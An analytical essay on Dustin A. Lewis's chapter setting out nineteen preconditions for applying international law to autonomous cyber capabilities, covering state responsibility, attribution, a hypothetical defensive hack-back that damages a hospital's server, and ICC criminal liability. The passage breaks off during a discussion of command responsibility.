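# Dustin A. Lewis on the preconditions for applying international law to autonomous cyber capabilities

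## How the question arose: cyber autonomy and legal responsibility before 2021

Dustin A. Lewis is the research director of the Program on International Law and Armed Conflict at Harvard Law School. His chapter "Preconditions for Applying International Law to Autonomous Cyber Capabilities" appeared in Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. Lewis asks what people must know, decide and be able to find out before they can satisfactorily apply international law to a cyber tool that runs without real-time human direction. He answers that international law binds states and organisations, but only human beings can carry it out. Human beings must therefore be able to detect the use of such a tool, trace it to a responsible party, understand it and judge it. He divides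 this answer into nineteen preconditions covering the people using the tool, outsiders assessing its use, and the International Criminal Court (ICC). He calls the exercise a thought experiment and qualifies nearly every step with "arguably".

Lewis is a generalist in the law of war. His United Nations biography lists work on how armed conflicts end, protecting medical care, the legal meaning of states' silence about the use of force, and algorithmic systems.

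### Two debates that rarely met

For years lawyers debated cyber operations and autonomous weapons in separate meetings. The main forum on autonomous weapons was the Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members agreed that states developing these weapons should consider hacking and false data, but they avoided the idea that a weapon might itself be autonomous software. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons also left out cyber, because time was short and the subject was already complicated enough.

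Cyber lawyers, in turn, paid little attention to autonomy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, acknowledges in its definitions that worms and software agents can operate autonomously, but does not discuss the point further. Liivoja and Väljataga find it odd that autonomy and cyber operations were treated separately, since almost any cyber tool follows instructions written in advance.

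The Tallinn centre brought the two debates together. In 2019 it published an exploratory working paper by Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga. They asked, among other things, what happens to legal tests that depend on intent when software acts unattended, and whether software can judge how severe an attack is or take precautions. The book, which was Naagel's idea, followed during the pandemic. It has thirteen chapters, whose authors commented on one another's drafts. The views in it are their own, not NATO's.

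### What "autonomous" means here

Under the book's broad definition, a system operates autonomously if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. The system need not be intelligent, and it can be autonomous in one function while depending on people for the rest.

The standard example is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Somebody had to get it into the plant, perhaps through a contractor. Once inside, it manipulated data without further instructions from its makers.

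Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, also uses Stuxnet in his chapter, to show how much human work can go into an autonomous tool. He quotes an analysis by the security company Symantec, which estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months. They would have needed a replica of the plant's equipment for testing, and they compromised two digital certificates to make the malware look legitimate. McFarland argues that autonomy is human control applied in advance, and that software like this only appears to choose its targets. A program may be instructed to damage any system that matches a stored description and otherwise keep searching, but its developers chose the targets when they wrote the description.

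Lewis builds on this to define an autonomous cyber capability as one that produces effects through a system involving software, where people supply the control inputs beforehand and so can interact with the system only partly, or not at all, during the operation. He calls a particular use of such a capability an "employment".

McFarland extends the argument to software that keeps learning after its release. The operator may not know which rules the program is following at a given moment, but McFarland treats the learning process as an expression of the operator's intent because the operator wanted the program to learn. This is reasonable from an engineering standpoint, but it settles less of the legal question than it seems to, because an operator can want a program to adapt without wanting or foreseeing what it does next.

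### The law of responsibility

International lawyers distinguish primary rules from secondary ones. Primary rules set out what a state must or must not do, such as respect other states' sovereignty or direct attacks only at military targets. Secondary rules determine what follows when a state breaks a primary rule. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the secondary rules for states in 2001 and for international organisations in 2011. These rules apply unless a treaty or a special rule displaces them.

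Suppose a state releases a worm against a rival's radar network, and the worm spreads into the power grid of a neutral neighbour. A lawyer for the neighbour would have four matters to work through:

- **Attribution.** Does the law treat the release of the worm as the state's own conduct? This is a legal question, separate from the technical work of tracing the code to a keyboard, though it usually depends on that work.
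- **Breach.** Did the conduct violate a primary rule that binds this state?
- **Circumstances precluding wrongfulness.** Does the state have a recognised excuse, such as consent or self-defence?
- **Consequences.** If there is no excuse, the state must stop the act if it is still going on, promise not to repeat it where circumstances call for that, and make full reparation for the injury.

Liivoja and Väljataga point out that the duty to respect sovereignty contains no reference to knowledge or intent, so on their reading a state can breach it by accident. They think attribution is the harder problem for state responsibility, but it is equally hard for cyber operations in which a person types every command.

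A state could owe reparation for harm caused by a worm even if no individual is criminally responsible. The ICC tries only natural persons, and only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, a conviction normally requires both intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to engage in the conduct, and must have meant to cause the consequence or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who releases a worm knowing only that it might spread has taken a risk, and Liivoja and Väljataga doubt that international criminal law deals adequately with such recklessness or negligence. Many people may also have shaped the code, which makes it difficult to say who committed the act.

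### From war algorithms to a checklist

Lewis came to cyber operations from the debate about autonomous weapons, which he and two Harvard colleagues had already tried to widen. In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) coined the term "war algorithm" for any algorithm that is written in computer code, runs through a constructed system and can operate in relation to armed conflict. The term covers software for guarding detainees or moving supplies as well as software for firing missiles. The report's executive summary lists four legal concepts that self-learning algorithms seem to challenge: attribution, control, foreseeability and "reconstructability". According to its conclusion, efforts to agree a dedicated regime for autonomous weapons might meet the same frustrations as earlier efforts on cyber warfare.

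In 2018 the AI Initiative, a funder of work on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence, backed two more years of this research under Naz Modirzadeh and Lewis. In 2019 Lewis wrote an early product of that work, a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) about the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires such reviews of the states that have joined it. Lewis listed sixteen things a reviewer might check when a weapon involves AI. They included whether anyone could explain what the system did, whether its operators could monitor it while it ran, and whether its code assumed that everybody is a lawful target until shown otherwise, which would reverse the legal presumption of civilian status. He added that listing an item implied nothing about whether the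 law already required it. A reader commented on the post to ask whether the same elements would be relevant to cyber capabilities.

### The 2020 article

In 2020 Lewis moved from listing useful checks to arguing about what existing law requires. Lewis (2020), an article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, begins with a deadlock in the Group of Governmental Experts, which he described again that September in Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*. The United States, Russia and a few other states, including Australia and Israel, held that existing law was mostly sufficient and that carefully limited automation could even spare civilians. Dozens of states wanted new rules. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a treaty to secure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any member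 can block a result, and Russia did not attend in September 2020.

Lewis left the treaty question open and asked both camps a narrower one: what would have to be true of a given use of AI in war before anyone could apply the existing law of responsibility to it? He starts from the general concepts of responsibility, such as attribution and breach, then takes a rule that binds the state and turns each of its requirements into a property that the use of the technology must have. He calls these properties "specific attributes".

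One of Lewis's examples is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The attacker must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Lewis draws ten attributes from this provision.

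The first two attributes come from the verbs in the duty, since it must be possible to cancel the attack and to suspend it. The next seven come from the facts that trigger the duty. It must be possible to discern whether the target is military, whether it has special protection, what loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects or combination of these the attack may cause, and what military advantage the attacker anticipates. The last is the capacity to weigh the harm against the advantage. Lewis does not decide how far software may help with the eight attributes that involve judgment, but says the question needs attention.

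Stuxnet shows how awkward even the first two can be in cyber operations. According to a technical study that McFarland quotes, the worm's developers expected no internet connection at the plant and put all of its logic into its code. Article 57 covers only attacks in armed conflict, so it may never have applied to Stuxnet. But in a wartime operation of the same design, nobody could recall the worm, so any decision to cancel the attack would have to be made by the code, under conditions that someone had anticipated.

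Lewis writes that the absence of an attribute would preclude the application of responsibility, and that the use "may arguably be impermissible" for that reason. This is the boldest claim in the article, and the derivation does not fully support it. Article 57(2)(b) imposes a duty on attackers only if something becomes apparent. An artillery shell cannot be recalled in flight, yet lawyers do not generally conclude that artillery is illegal. A missing off-switch does not obviously preclude responsibility either, since a court might well hold a state in breach precisely because it released something it could not stop.

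The argument is stronger for reconstructability, which Lewis connects to attribution, breach and consequences. He means being able to piece together a system's inputs, functions, dependencies and outputs, and to establish who chose them. In 2019 he wanted this to be possible during and after use, and by 2020 before use as well. His rough test is whether a legal body, perhaps a court, could examine what happened.

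In one of Lewis's scenarios, two states jointly use AI to pick out and rank targets. If a strike then hits a clinic, an investigator needs to know whose data was used, which version of the model ran and who approved its settings. Without those answers, the investigator may be unable to attribute the strike to the right state or to tell whether the same fault is still producing unlawful strikes, which matters because a state must stop a continuing breach. In this case, a missing attribute can prevent the law from being applied. It does not follow that a use of force is unlawful because nobody could later reconstruct it. States have always run secret operations, and difficulty of proof has not normally counted as a violation in itself.

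Lewis anticipated two objections. The first was that the law of responsibility covers armed groups in less detail than states. He replied that the law of armed conflict binds all parties to a conflict equally, so the same attributes could apply to armed groups with suitable changes. The second, which was closer to the dispute in Geneva, was that working only from existing duties neglects the states calling for new ones. Lewis answered that this objection assumes those states have already described a new duty in enough detail, which is disputed. He argued that spelling out the attributes would show what the law requires now in more detail than the diplomats had managed, and both camps could then see whether anything was missing.

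That is a good answer to a government that wants a treaty because it finds the present law vague. It is a weaker answer to one that thinks a machine should never select people to kill, because such a government could accept every attribute on Lewis's list and still want to ban a weapon that satisfied them all.

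## What the state using the system must know and do

Eight of Lewis's nineteen preconditions concern the people who act for the state or international organisation using an autonomous cyber capability, whom he calls its human agents. They include the engineers who write the software, the operators who run it and the lawyers who advise on it.

All eight depend on what Lewis means by applying the law satisfactorily. In his chapter for Liivoja and Väljataga, it means bringing a binding rule to bear on a particular use of a capability in a way that fits the rule's object and purpose, helps people observe the rule, and helps hold violators responsible. He takes "bringing to bear" partly from the Oxford English Dictionary, but the rest of his definition goes well beyond the dictionary's. Suppose a ministry's lawyers correctly conclude that an operation broke the law, but only a year after it ended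 and in a file that nobody else will read. They have applied the law in the ordinary sense, but not satisfactorily in Lewis's sense, because their conclusion helped nobody observe the rule and has no consequences for the state.

Lewis gives every precondition the same form. He names something that human agents arguably need to do and says that, if the premise behind it is valid, failing to do it "may be preclusive of an element integral to a satisfactory application" of international law. Even if the premise is valid, the failure might not prevent the law from being applied satisfactorily, and it would not follow that using the tool is unlawful. Lewis's 2020 article went further, suggesting that a missing attribute might make the use itself impermissible.

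The weaker claim is easier to defend because Lewis does not have to call an operation illegal when officials who do not understand their own software happen to break no rule. But it also puts less pressure on governments, since one that neglects several of the preconditions can reply that it has not violated anything.

### A defensive tool and a hospital

An invented case shows what the preconditions require. State A's defence ministry protects its networks with software that can also act outside them. When the software detects an attack, it traces the traffic to its source and disables the machine sending it, without asking an operator. One night it traces an attack to a server in a commercial data centre in State B. It corrupts the server's firmware, the built-in code the server needs to start, and the data centre has to replace the hardware. Criminals had hijacked the server, which also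 held a hospital's patient records. The hospital loses access to the records for two days and postpones operations. A and B are at peace, and nobody in A knew that the hospital used the server.

Liivoja and Väljataga think defensive tools that act in other people's networks raise harder legal questions than offensive ones. States generally build an offensive tool for a single operation, so lawyers can study its target and intended effects in some detail. A defensive tool of this kind has to identify the threat, locate its source and choose a response when the attack comes. It may also have to work in both peacetime and war, which have different rules.

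### Before and during the operation

Lewis's first precondition is that human beings exercise and implement international law on behalf of A, the state using the system. People applied the law if A's lawyers decided in advance which servers the tool could disable and its engineers wrote that decision into the code. If the software itself determined a server's legal status, then on Lewis's premise no one applied the law.

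The second requirement is that A's human agents sufficiently understand how the tool will perform and what effects it will have in the specific circumstances. For Lewis, this means understanding the whole socio-technical system, which includes the software and the people, data, machines and organisations on which its behaviour depends. A's engineers may know exactly how the tool corrupts firmware and still not know that data centres often put several customers on one machine. In the invented case, knowing about the shared machines mattered more. Lewis does not say how much understanding is sufficient, or whether it is enough for an engineer to understand the software while a lawyer understands the law. He requires only that "one or more" agents have the necessary understanding.

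Third, they must determine which law applies. This is difficult in peacetime because governments disagree about sovereignty in cyberspace. Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* project, sets out the positions in Liivoja and Väljataga. The British attorney general said in 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. But in 2019 the French armed forces ministry treated any cyberattack by a state on French systems as a violation of sovereignty. On the view Schmitt describes as prevailing, an operation violates sovereignty at least when it permanently disables equipment or forces its owner to replace it. Ruining the server would violate B's sovereignty on the French and prevailing views. On the British view, A's lawyers would instead ask whether the operation was a coercive intervention in B's affairs or a use of force.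 If A and B were at war, international humanitarian law would also apply, including its special protection for hospitals.

The fourth precondition is a legal assessment before the employment. Lewis would allow only employments that pass this assessment, and only under the conditions on which they passed. But it is unclear when the employment of a standing defence begins. If it begins each time the tool picks a server, a person would have to approve every response, and the ministry would lose the speed for which it bought the tool. If it begins when the ministry switches the tool on, its lawyers have to assess a whole class of responses against servers they don't yet know about.

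In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC accepts this second burden in full for weapons in armed conflict. It asks commanders to assess in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. It adds that they can do this only if they tightly restrict the weapon and the setting in which it operates.

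Lewis's fifth precondition is that human agents must impose whatever limits or prohibitions the applicable law requires, both before and during the capability's use. A's ministry might allow the tool to block traffic from abroad but not to damage foreign hardware, or might forbid it to touch a machine until it has checked for medical data. Unlike the other preconditions, this one covers limits that the law already requires, so a state that ignores them may well break the law as well as fail to apply it satisfactorily.

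Lewis says people must be able to monitor, suspend or cancel the operation only "to the extent, if any" that the law requires, so he does not call for constant monitoring. But they must revise the limits if the circumstances or the system's dependencies materially change after the operation starts. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is stricter about wartime cyber operations. Its experts agreed that the duty of constant care for civilians requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during planning.

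Revising the limits is hard because, by Lewis's definition, the tool operates partly or entirely without human interaction. Suppose A's ministry set the limits in January and the hospital moved its records to the server in March. Somebody in A would have to learn of the move, which is difficult from another country, and then change the tool's instructions. If the tool accepts updates, the ministry can at least try to change them. If it has to run on its built-in instructions alone, like Stuxnet, the ministry must write in a response to each likely change beforehand, or restrict the tool to so few targets and so short a time that a material change is unlikely. The precondition therefore seems very hard to meet with software that runs for months without anyone able to change it, though Lewis does not draw this conclusion.

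### After the server fails

The sixth precondition is that A's agents assess, after the tool has been used, whether its use was legal. They must work out who did what and in what circumstances, and whether the tool performed as they expected and stayed within its legal limits. Even if it stayed within every limit, they may find that the limits themselves were wrong. They also need records, but a covert tool designed to leave no trace for the enemy may leave none for the ministry's own investigators either.

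Seventh, A's agents assess whether A is responsible. They can easily attribute the operation to A because their own ministry ran the tool. Whether there was a breach depends on their view of sovereignty. They must also consider excuses. A might call the operation a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop violating its rights. But a state may direct countermeasures only against the state responsible for the earlier violation, and the attack on the ministry came from criminals. A would have to argue that B had itself broken the law, for instance by knowingly allowing the criminals to use its territory.

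If A's agents find that A breached international law without an excuse, the eighth precondition requires them to help hold A responsible, if necessary by imposing the consequences on their own state. They would stop the tool from disabling more servers in this way and arrange reparation to B for the harm to the data centre and the hospital.

This last precondition comes almost directly from Lewis's definition of satisfactory application, which includes helping responsibility follow from a breach. The two assessments after the event come from it nearly as directly, because nobody can help responsibility follow from a breach that nobody has looked for. A reader who thinks applying the law well means only reaching the right legal answer could therefore reject all three.

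They do have some support outside the definition. A state in breach of international law must already stop the breach and make reparation, and it can hardly do either without finding out what happened. The need to understand the tool depends much less on the definition, since a lawyer can't reliably reach the right answer without knowing what the software will do.

### Whether software may apply the law

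Lewis states the humans-only precondition in two ways. In the body of the chapter, he writes that existing law presupposes that its exercise and implementation are "reserved solely to humans", so a state may not give any part of that task to an artificial agent. In the conclusion, he calls humans "the (at least primary) legal agents". Under the first version, A's tool may not judge whether a server is a lawful target, but under the second it might be allowed to, provided that people remain in charge of applying the law as a whole.

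Lewis cites two government documents in support. Switzerland wrote in a 2016 paper on autonomous weapons that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols were conceived on the assumption that states and individual humans would carry them out. The US Defense Department says in its *Law of War Manual* that persons, rather than weapons, must comply with the law of war. Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor quoted in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), likewise holds that humanitarian law is addressed only to human beings.

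All of this is good evidence about who bears the duty, but weaker evidence that they must carry out every step themselves. A company director who must file accurate accounts can use accounting software and is still liable if the accounts are wrong. The Swiss remark about the conventions is also historical, and drafters who had only people in mind were not necessarily forbidding anything else.

Another passage of the same Swiss paper counts against the strict version. It is quoted in *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 4*, a bulletin on the UN weapons talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Switzerland found it "difficult today to conceive" of an autonomous weapon that could reliably comply with humanitarian law without any human control, given the state of robotics and artificial intelligence at the time. The state of the technology would hardly matter if the law already ruled out delegation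 whatever the machine could do. Switzerland (2024) still insisted that humans must ensure compliance with the law, but it accepted that they could exert or embed control at suitable stages of a weapon's life.

Liivoja and Väljataga reject the strict version in their introduction. They consider it backward to ask whether an autonomous system can comply with the law, because the duty falls on the people, states and organisations using it. If a system is technically able to make an assessment that the law requires, the operator may entrust the assessment to it. Otherwise, people have to decide in advance, intervene while the system runs, restrict its surroundings or combine these measures.

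For the details they refer to another contributor, Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University who has advised US commanders in Iraq and the Balkans. Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) examines Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, from which Lewis drew his ten attributes. Besides the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, the article requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. Jensen argues that these rules require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it. If software can one day perform it better than humans can, he would prefer to use the software to get the "best application possible."

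The wording of Article 57 is a difficulty for him because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reads this as requiring human judgment. Jensen reads it as spreading responsibility across the chain of command, and borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a fighter pilot bombs a target he cannot see because of bad weather. Planners and a lawyer have already approved the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and done no legal analysis, yet attacks like this are routine.

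The example does not fully support Jensen's argument. The pilot did not make the legal judgment, but other people had made it earlier and elsewhere. Jensen has therefore shown that the law does not require the person who releases the weapon to make that judgment, but not that the law would be satisfied if nobody had made it.

Jensen still requires autonomous weapons, including cyber weapons, to be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to outside information or evidence they gather themselves, although he accepts that this duty ends once a missile or shell has left its launcher. States would have to test for this ability in their legal reviews of new weapons, and repeat the review for any weapon that learns in the field. He also conceded in 2020 that technology could not yet exercise humanlike judgment.

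Part of his case rests on disagreement among governments. Major Bryan Jack, a US Army lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* after a symposium in May 2025, reported that states still had not agreed on what human control means, and that some doubted the law required it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds wide agreement that lawful warfare needs something like "context-appropriate human judgment", and growing agreement that people may exercise it before deployment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. So governments largely agree that people must answer for the result, but not on which judgments people must make themselves. This is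 a problem for the strict version of Lewis's premise, but it does not prove Jensen right, because Article 57 can still require something even if states disagree about what it requires.

The ICRC comes closest to the strict version. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (first edition, 2025) starts from the same point as Lewis, that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so applying the law depends on human decisions. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful.

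That line between technical and legal tasks is hard to find in the invented case. Matching traffic to a known pattern of attack is a technical task, and deciding that A may disable the server is a legal one. But if A's lawyers have ruled that a match is enough, the technical result settles the legal question. People have then made a legal judgment about servers in general, but not about this one. That might satisfy even the strict version of the premise, and the hospital would still lose its records. A tool that could recognise medical data and stop might have done better than the lawyers' rule.

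For this reason, the weaker version, with humans as the primary agents, seems better, and the second precondition, on understanding the tool, matters more than the first. An operator who leaves a judgment to software needs good reason to think the software can make it. Such reason may be hard to find. According to Jack, none of the technical experts at the 2025 symposium would say what level of accuracy to expect from lethal autonomous weapons, even ten to fifteen years ahead. Without such a standard, an operator cannot tell whether a system meets Liivoja and Väljataga's condition that it be able to make the assessment.

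## What outsiders and the International Criminal Court must be able to establish

Eleven of Lewis's nineteen preconditions concern people who took no part in using the autonomous cyber capability. Six cover what he calls non-involved humans, such as another state's legal advisers or the judges of an international court hearing a case between two states. Five cover the people who carry out the Rome Statute, including the ICC's prosecutors and judges and the defence counsel who appear before it. Both lists start from the premise that only humans may apply international law, which is as doubtful here as it was for the state's own officials.

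### What State B has to find out

In the hospital case, officials in State A know that their ministry ran the tool, while State B's only evidence is a server that won't start. Beyond the humans-only premise, Lewis requires B's officials to discover the conduct, attribute it to a state or organisation, identify the law that applies to it, assess whether it violated that law and, if it did, help impose responsibility for it.

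Unlike A's own officials, B has to discover what happened. Corrupted firmware can look like an ordinary hardware fault, and if B's technicians do find signs of tampering, they will probably suspect the criminals who had already hijacked the server. So A could owe B reparation without B ever learning of it.

Attribution begins with technical work. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Individual Criminal Responsibility for War Crimes*, another chapter of the book, Abhimanyu George Jain (2021) describes a growing view that tracing a cyber operation is an art rather than a science. The result depends partly on who investigates, how long they have and what standard of proof they apply. He cites the researchers Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who ask first how an attack worked, then what it was, and finally who was behind it and why. The uncertainty grows with each step. B's technicians might establish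 within days that code from abroad rewrote the firmware, but need months to connect it to A's ministry.

Once they make that connection, attributing the conduct to A is straightforward, because a ministry is an organ of the state. It would be harder if A had hired a company to run the tool. Samuli Haataja's chapter in the book, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility* (2021), sets out the rules. If A's law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, for instance by defending government networks, A is responsible for the company's conduct even when it goes further than A allowed. Otherwise, B has to show that A instructed or directed the company, or had effective control over the particular operation. Supplying malware and general encouragement is not enough. Most of the evidence would be in contracts and messages that B has never seen.

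B's lawyers must then work out which rules bind A. In Lewis's example, a wartime operation, they would need to know whether A has joined Additional Protocol I and, if not, whether the rule they rely on binds A as customary law. In peacetime, the choice of rule may decide the case. Schmitt argues that the ban on intervening in another state's affairs implicitly requires an intent to coerce, so accidental harm to a hospital cannot breach it. On the British view of sovereignty, B might then have no claim unless the damage amounted to a use of force.

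To assess the violation, B's officials repeat the analysis that A's own agents had to do. If A is responsible, B might sue or raise the matter in private diplomatic messages, an option Lewis also accepts. Either way, B has to know whether the tool is still running and what injury it caused, including the cost of the hospital's two lost days.

### A demand on the people who build the tool

At almost every step, Lewis adds that the conduct must be "susceptible" to being discerned, attributed or evaluated by outsiders. This places a demand on the people who build and use the system, as well as on investigators. If A's engineers designed the tool to erase its logs and disguise its origin, B's investigators could fail even if they made no mistakes. Only A can make the conduct discoverable, by keeping records and making the tool's work distinguishable from that of the criminals it was chasing.

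Lewis applies the same word to remedies, so A's conduct must also be something A can promise not to repeat, where such a promise is due. That is difficult when software behaves in ways its makers don't expect. A can promise to switch the tool off, but if A wants to keep using it, A can't honestly promise to avoid hitting another hospital unless it can predict which servers the tool will select.

A has little reason to cooperate. A ministry has an interest in understanding its own software, because otherwise it may damage something it meant to protect. But if it hides its operations well, it may never be held responsible for them. Lewis does not identify a rule that obliges A to leave evidence for B, and governments that value covert operations would resist one.

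He also leaves open how easy discovery has to be. A large intelligence service might trace the tool in a week, while a small state might never do so. The precondition does little for less-equipped states if only the best-equipped state needs to be able to discover the conduct, but hardly any covert operation would meet the precondition if every affected state must be able to discover it.

### Responsibility without understanding

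The most serious challenge to Lewis is that a state can be responsible for an operation that nobody understood. Schmitt writes that a state is responsible for an operation in which its military cyber unit uses an autonomous capability, even if the unit could not reasonably have anticipated the consequences. The legal test is the same with or without autonomy, though autonomy can make the facts harder to establish.

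Schmitt agrees with Liivoja and Väljataga that a state can violate sovereignty by accident. He imagines a state that sends a program to map a foreign network. International law generally tolerates such spying, but this program unexpectedly damages the network. If the damage is serious enough, the state has violated sovereignty, whatever it intended.

A might argue that it made a reasonable mistake about the server. International humanitarian law and human rights law can excuse an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, but lawyers disagree about whether other rules do. The International Law Commission holds that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk if it has misjudged the situation, and most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed. Schmitt would apply the same strict rule to violations of sovereignty, because otherwise B would bear the consequences of A's mistake. He adds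 that the less control a state has over an operation, the more logical it is for that state to bear the risk, which would make A's ignorance of what its tool might hit a reason to hold it responsible.

Haataja reaches a similar conclusion about software that is much less predictable than Stuxnet. His example is Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The competing programs had to repair their own flaws and exploit those of their rivals without human help, and Mayhem's decisions about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers. Haataja argues that a state would still be responsible for a program like this, because states are responsible for their organs even when officials exceed their authority.

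Haataja draws a comparison with the *Caire* case of 1929, in which Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City, and later killed him. Mexico was responsible because the soldiers had worn their uniforms and used their barracks, and so appeared to act for the state. Software has no uniform, so Haataja would look for other signs of state authority, such as servers known to belong to a particular agency. An attacker can fake these signs, so applying the legal rule depends on good technical tracing.

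Under the prevailing view of sovereignty, then, A is probably responsible in the hospital case, even though nobody in A foresaw the harm and nobody in B has heard of the tool.

Lewis does not answer this objection in his chapter, but his definition of satisfactory application supports a reply. A state can be responsible before anyone has applied the law to it, let alone applied it well. State A may owe State B reparation, but as long as B blames a hardware fault, the tool keeps running and the hospital receives nothing. Schmitt's analysis leaves room for this reply, because he assumes attribution for the sake of argument before turning to breach, while Lewis is asking how anyone could establish attribution in the first place.

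The reply succeeds, but it means that the preconditions describe only what people need to enforce the law. A is still responsible when people lack it. This is another reason to doubt Lewis's 2020 claim about missing attributes, at least for rules that do not require intent.

### Software as a legal person

A government might try to avoid responsibility by giving its software separate legal personality, much as it can turn a public agency into a company. A 2016 European Parliament report already suggested considering whether the most sophisticated robots could one day be "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

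Haataja argues that the manoeuvre would fail. Attribution under international law depends on an entity's actual connection to the state, whatever its status under domestic law. Software that depended completely on a state would count as one of its organs. The conduct of more independent software could still be attributed to the state if the state had empowered it to defend military networks, or if it acted on the state's instructions or under its control. Somebody has to write the program and probably register it, and Haataja thinks these human links will provide a basis for attribution.

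He also argues that software cannot act outside its instructions, because it cannot act contrary to its programming. This treats instructions and code as the same thing, but a bug in the code can make software do something nobody instructed it to do. The difference hardly matters for software that counts as a state organ, since states are responsible even for the unauthorised acts of their organs. It matters more for formally private software, where B would have to prove what A had instructed or controlled.

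In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin is more reluctant to treat software as an agent, because doing so implies that machines have a degree of subjectivity. She argues that state responsibility rests on human conduct. An operator who cannot meaningfully influence a fast or opaque system may do nothing that counts as conduct, but other people chose the system, set its limits and decided to deploy it. She therefore finds no "responsibility gap" for states.

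Her account fits the hospital case better than Haataja's thought experiment does. Nobody in A chose the server that night, but the ministry had decided to switch on a tool that could destroy foreign hardware without finding out who else was using it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* also treats these capabilities as human tools. It warns that automatic "hack-backs", like those A's tool carries out, would have to involve complex legal and factual assessments to be lawful.

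### The prosecutor's case

The ICC could not try anyone for a war crime on the facts so far, because A and B are at peace. Suppose instead that they are at war and that ruining the server counts as an attack under international humanitarian law. Besides the humans-only premise, Lewis's preconditions require the people at the court to discover an individual's conduct, determine whether the court has jurisdiction, adjudicate whether the conduct was a crime or contributed to one, and help impose a penalty. Here too, it must be possible to discover and evaluate the conduct.

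B needed to show only that A's ministry was responsible for the tool. A prosecutor must identify a person, such as the engineer who wrote the targeting rule, the lawyer who approved it or the commander who switched the tool on. The prosecutor must also prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

Jain thinks this standard is easier to meet in practice than it sounds. He cites research showing that juries often convict when they put the probability of guilt at only 50 to 75 percent. He also cites Nancy Combs, who reviewed trial transcripts from the international courts for Rwanda, Sierra Leone and East Timor and found serious weaknesses in the evidence behind many convictions. Jain notes that the standard varies but does not recommend lowering it. Still, convictions based on weak evidence are a cause for concern, and they hardly show that prosecutors can reliably find the right person behind an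 autonomous operation.

Even with the right person in court, the prosecutor has to prove the intent and knowledge that Article 30 normally requires. As Jain explains, the war crime of attacking civilian objects requires the accused to have deliberately launched an attack on something they knew to be civilian. A commander who knows that the tool will disable the hospital's server, and wants it to, meets that test. A commander who has no reason to doubt the tool is not to blame. The case is harder when engineers tell the commander that the tool sometimes hits civilian servers and the commander switches it on anyway. That commander has taken a serious risk without knowing that this attack would hit a civilian target. Lawyers call this the responsibility gap, and Jain also finds it where a person makes the final decision but relies on software they have reason to doubt.

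He argues that ordinary methods of proof narrow the gap. Judges seldom have a confession, so they infer intent from conduct and circumstances. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the attackers who shelled Sarajevo's Markale market in February 1994 had struck civilians intentionally or recklessly, relying on the absence of military targets nearby. Recklessness is not enough at the ICC, as Jain acknowledges. But in *Ntaganda*, ICC judges asked whether a reasonable person could have believed that the people under attack were fighters. A prosecutor could likewise ask what A's commander must have known.

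This would cover only the worst cases, and the accused could still rebut the inference. If the tool had disabled civilian servers in nine out of ten tests, a court might well conclude that the commander knew what would happen, but a single warning from an engineer would not support that conclusion.

Jain also argues that the ICC concentrates on grave crimes, usually large-scale or systematic ones, in which knowledge is easier to infer. This makes the gap less visible at the court but no smaller. A case about one ruined server, for example, would probably never come before the ICC.

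### Commanders who should have known

A prosecutor who cannot prove intent might turn to command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about crimes by forces under their effective control and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. This rule normally covers crimes by soldiers, including soldiers who use autonomous weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, propose extending it to crimes by the weapon itself. They argue that a weapon resembles a soldier because it makes some decisions of its own within a system of command.

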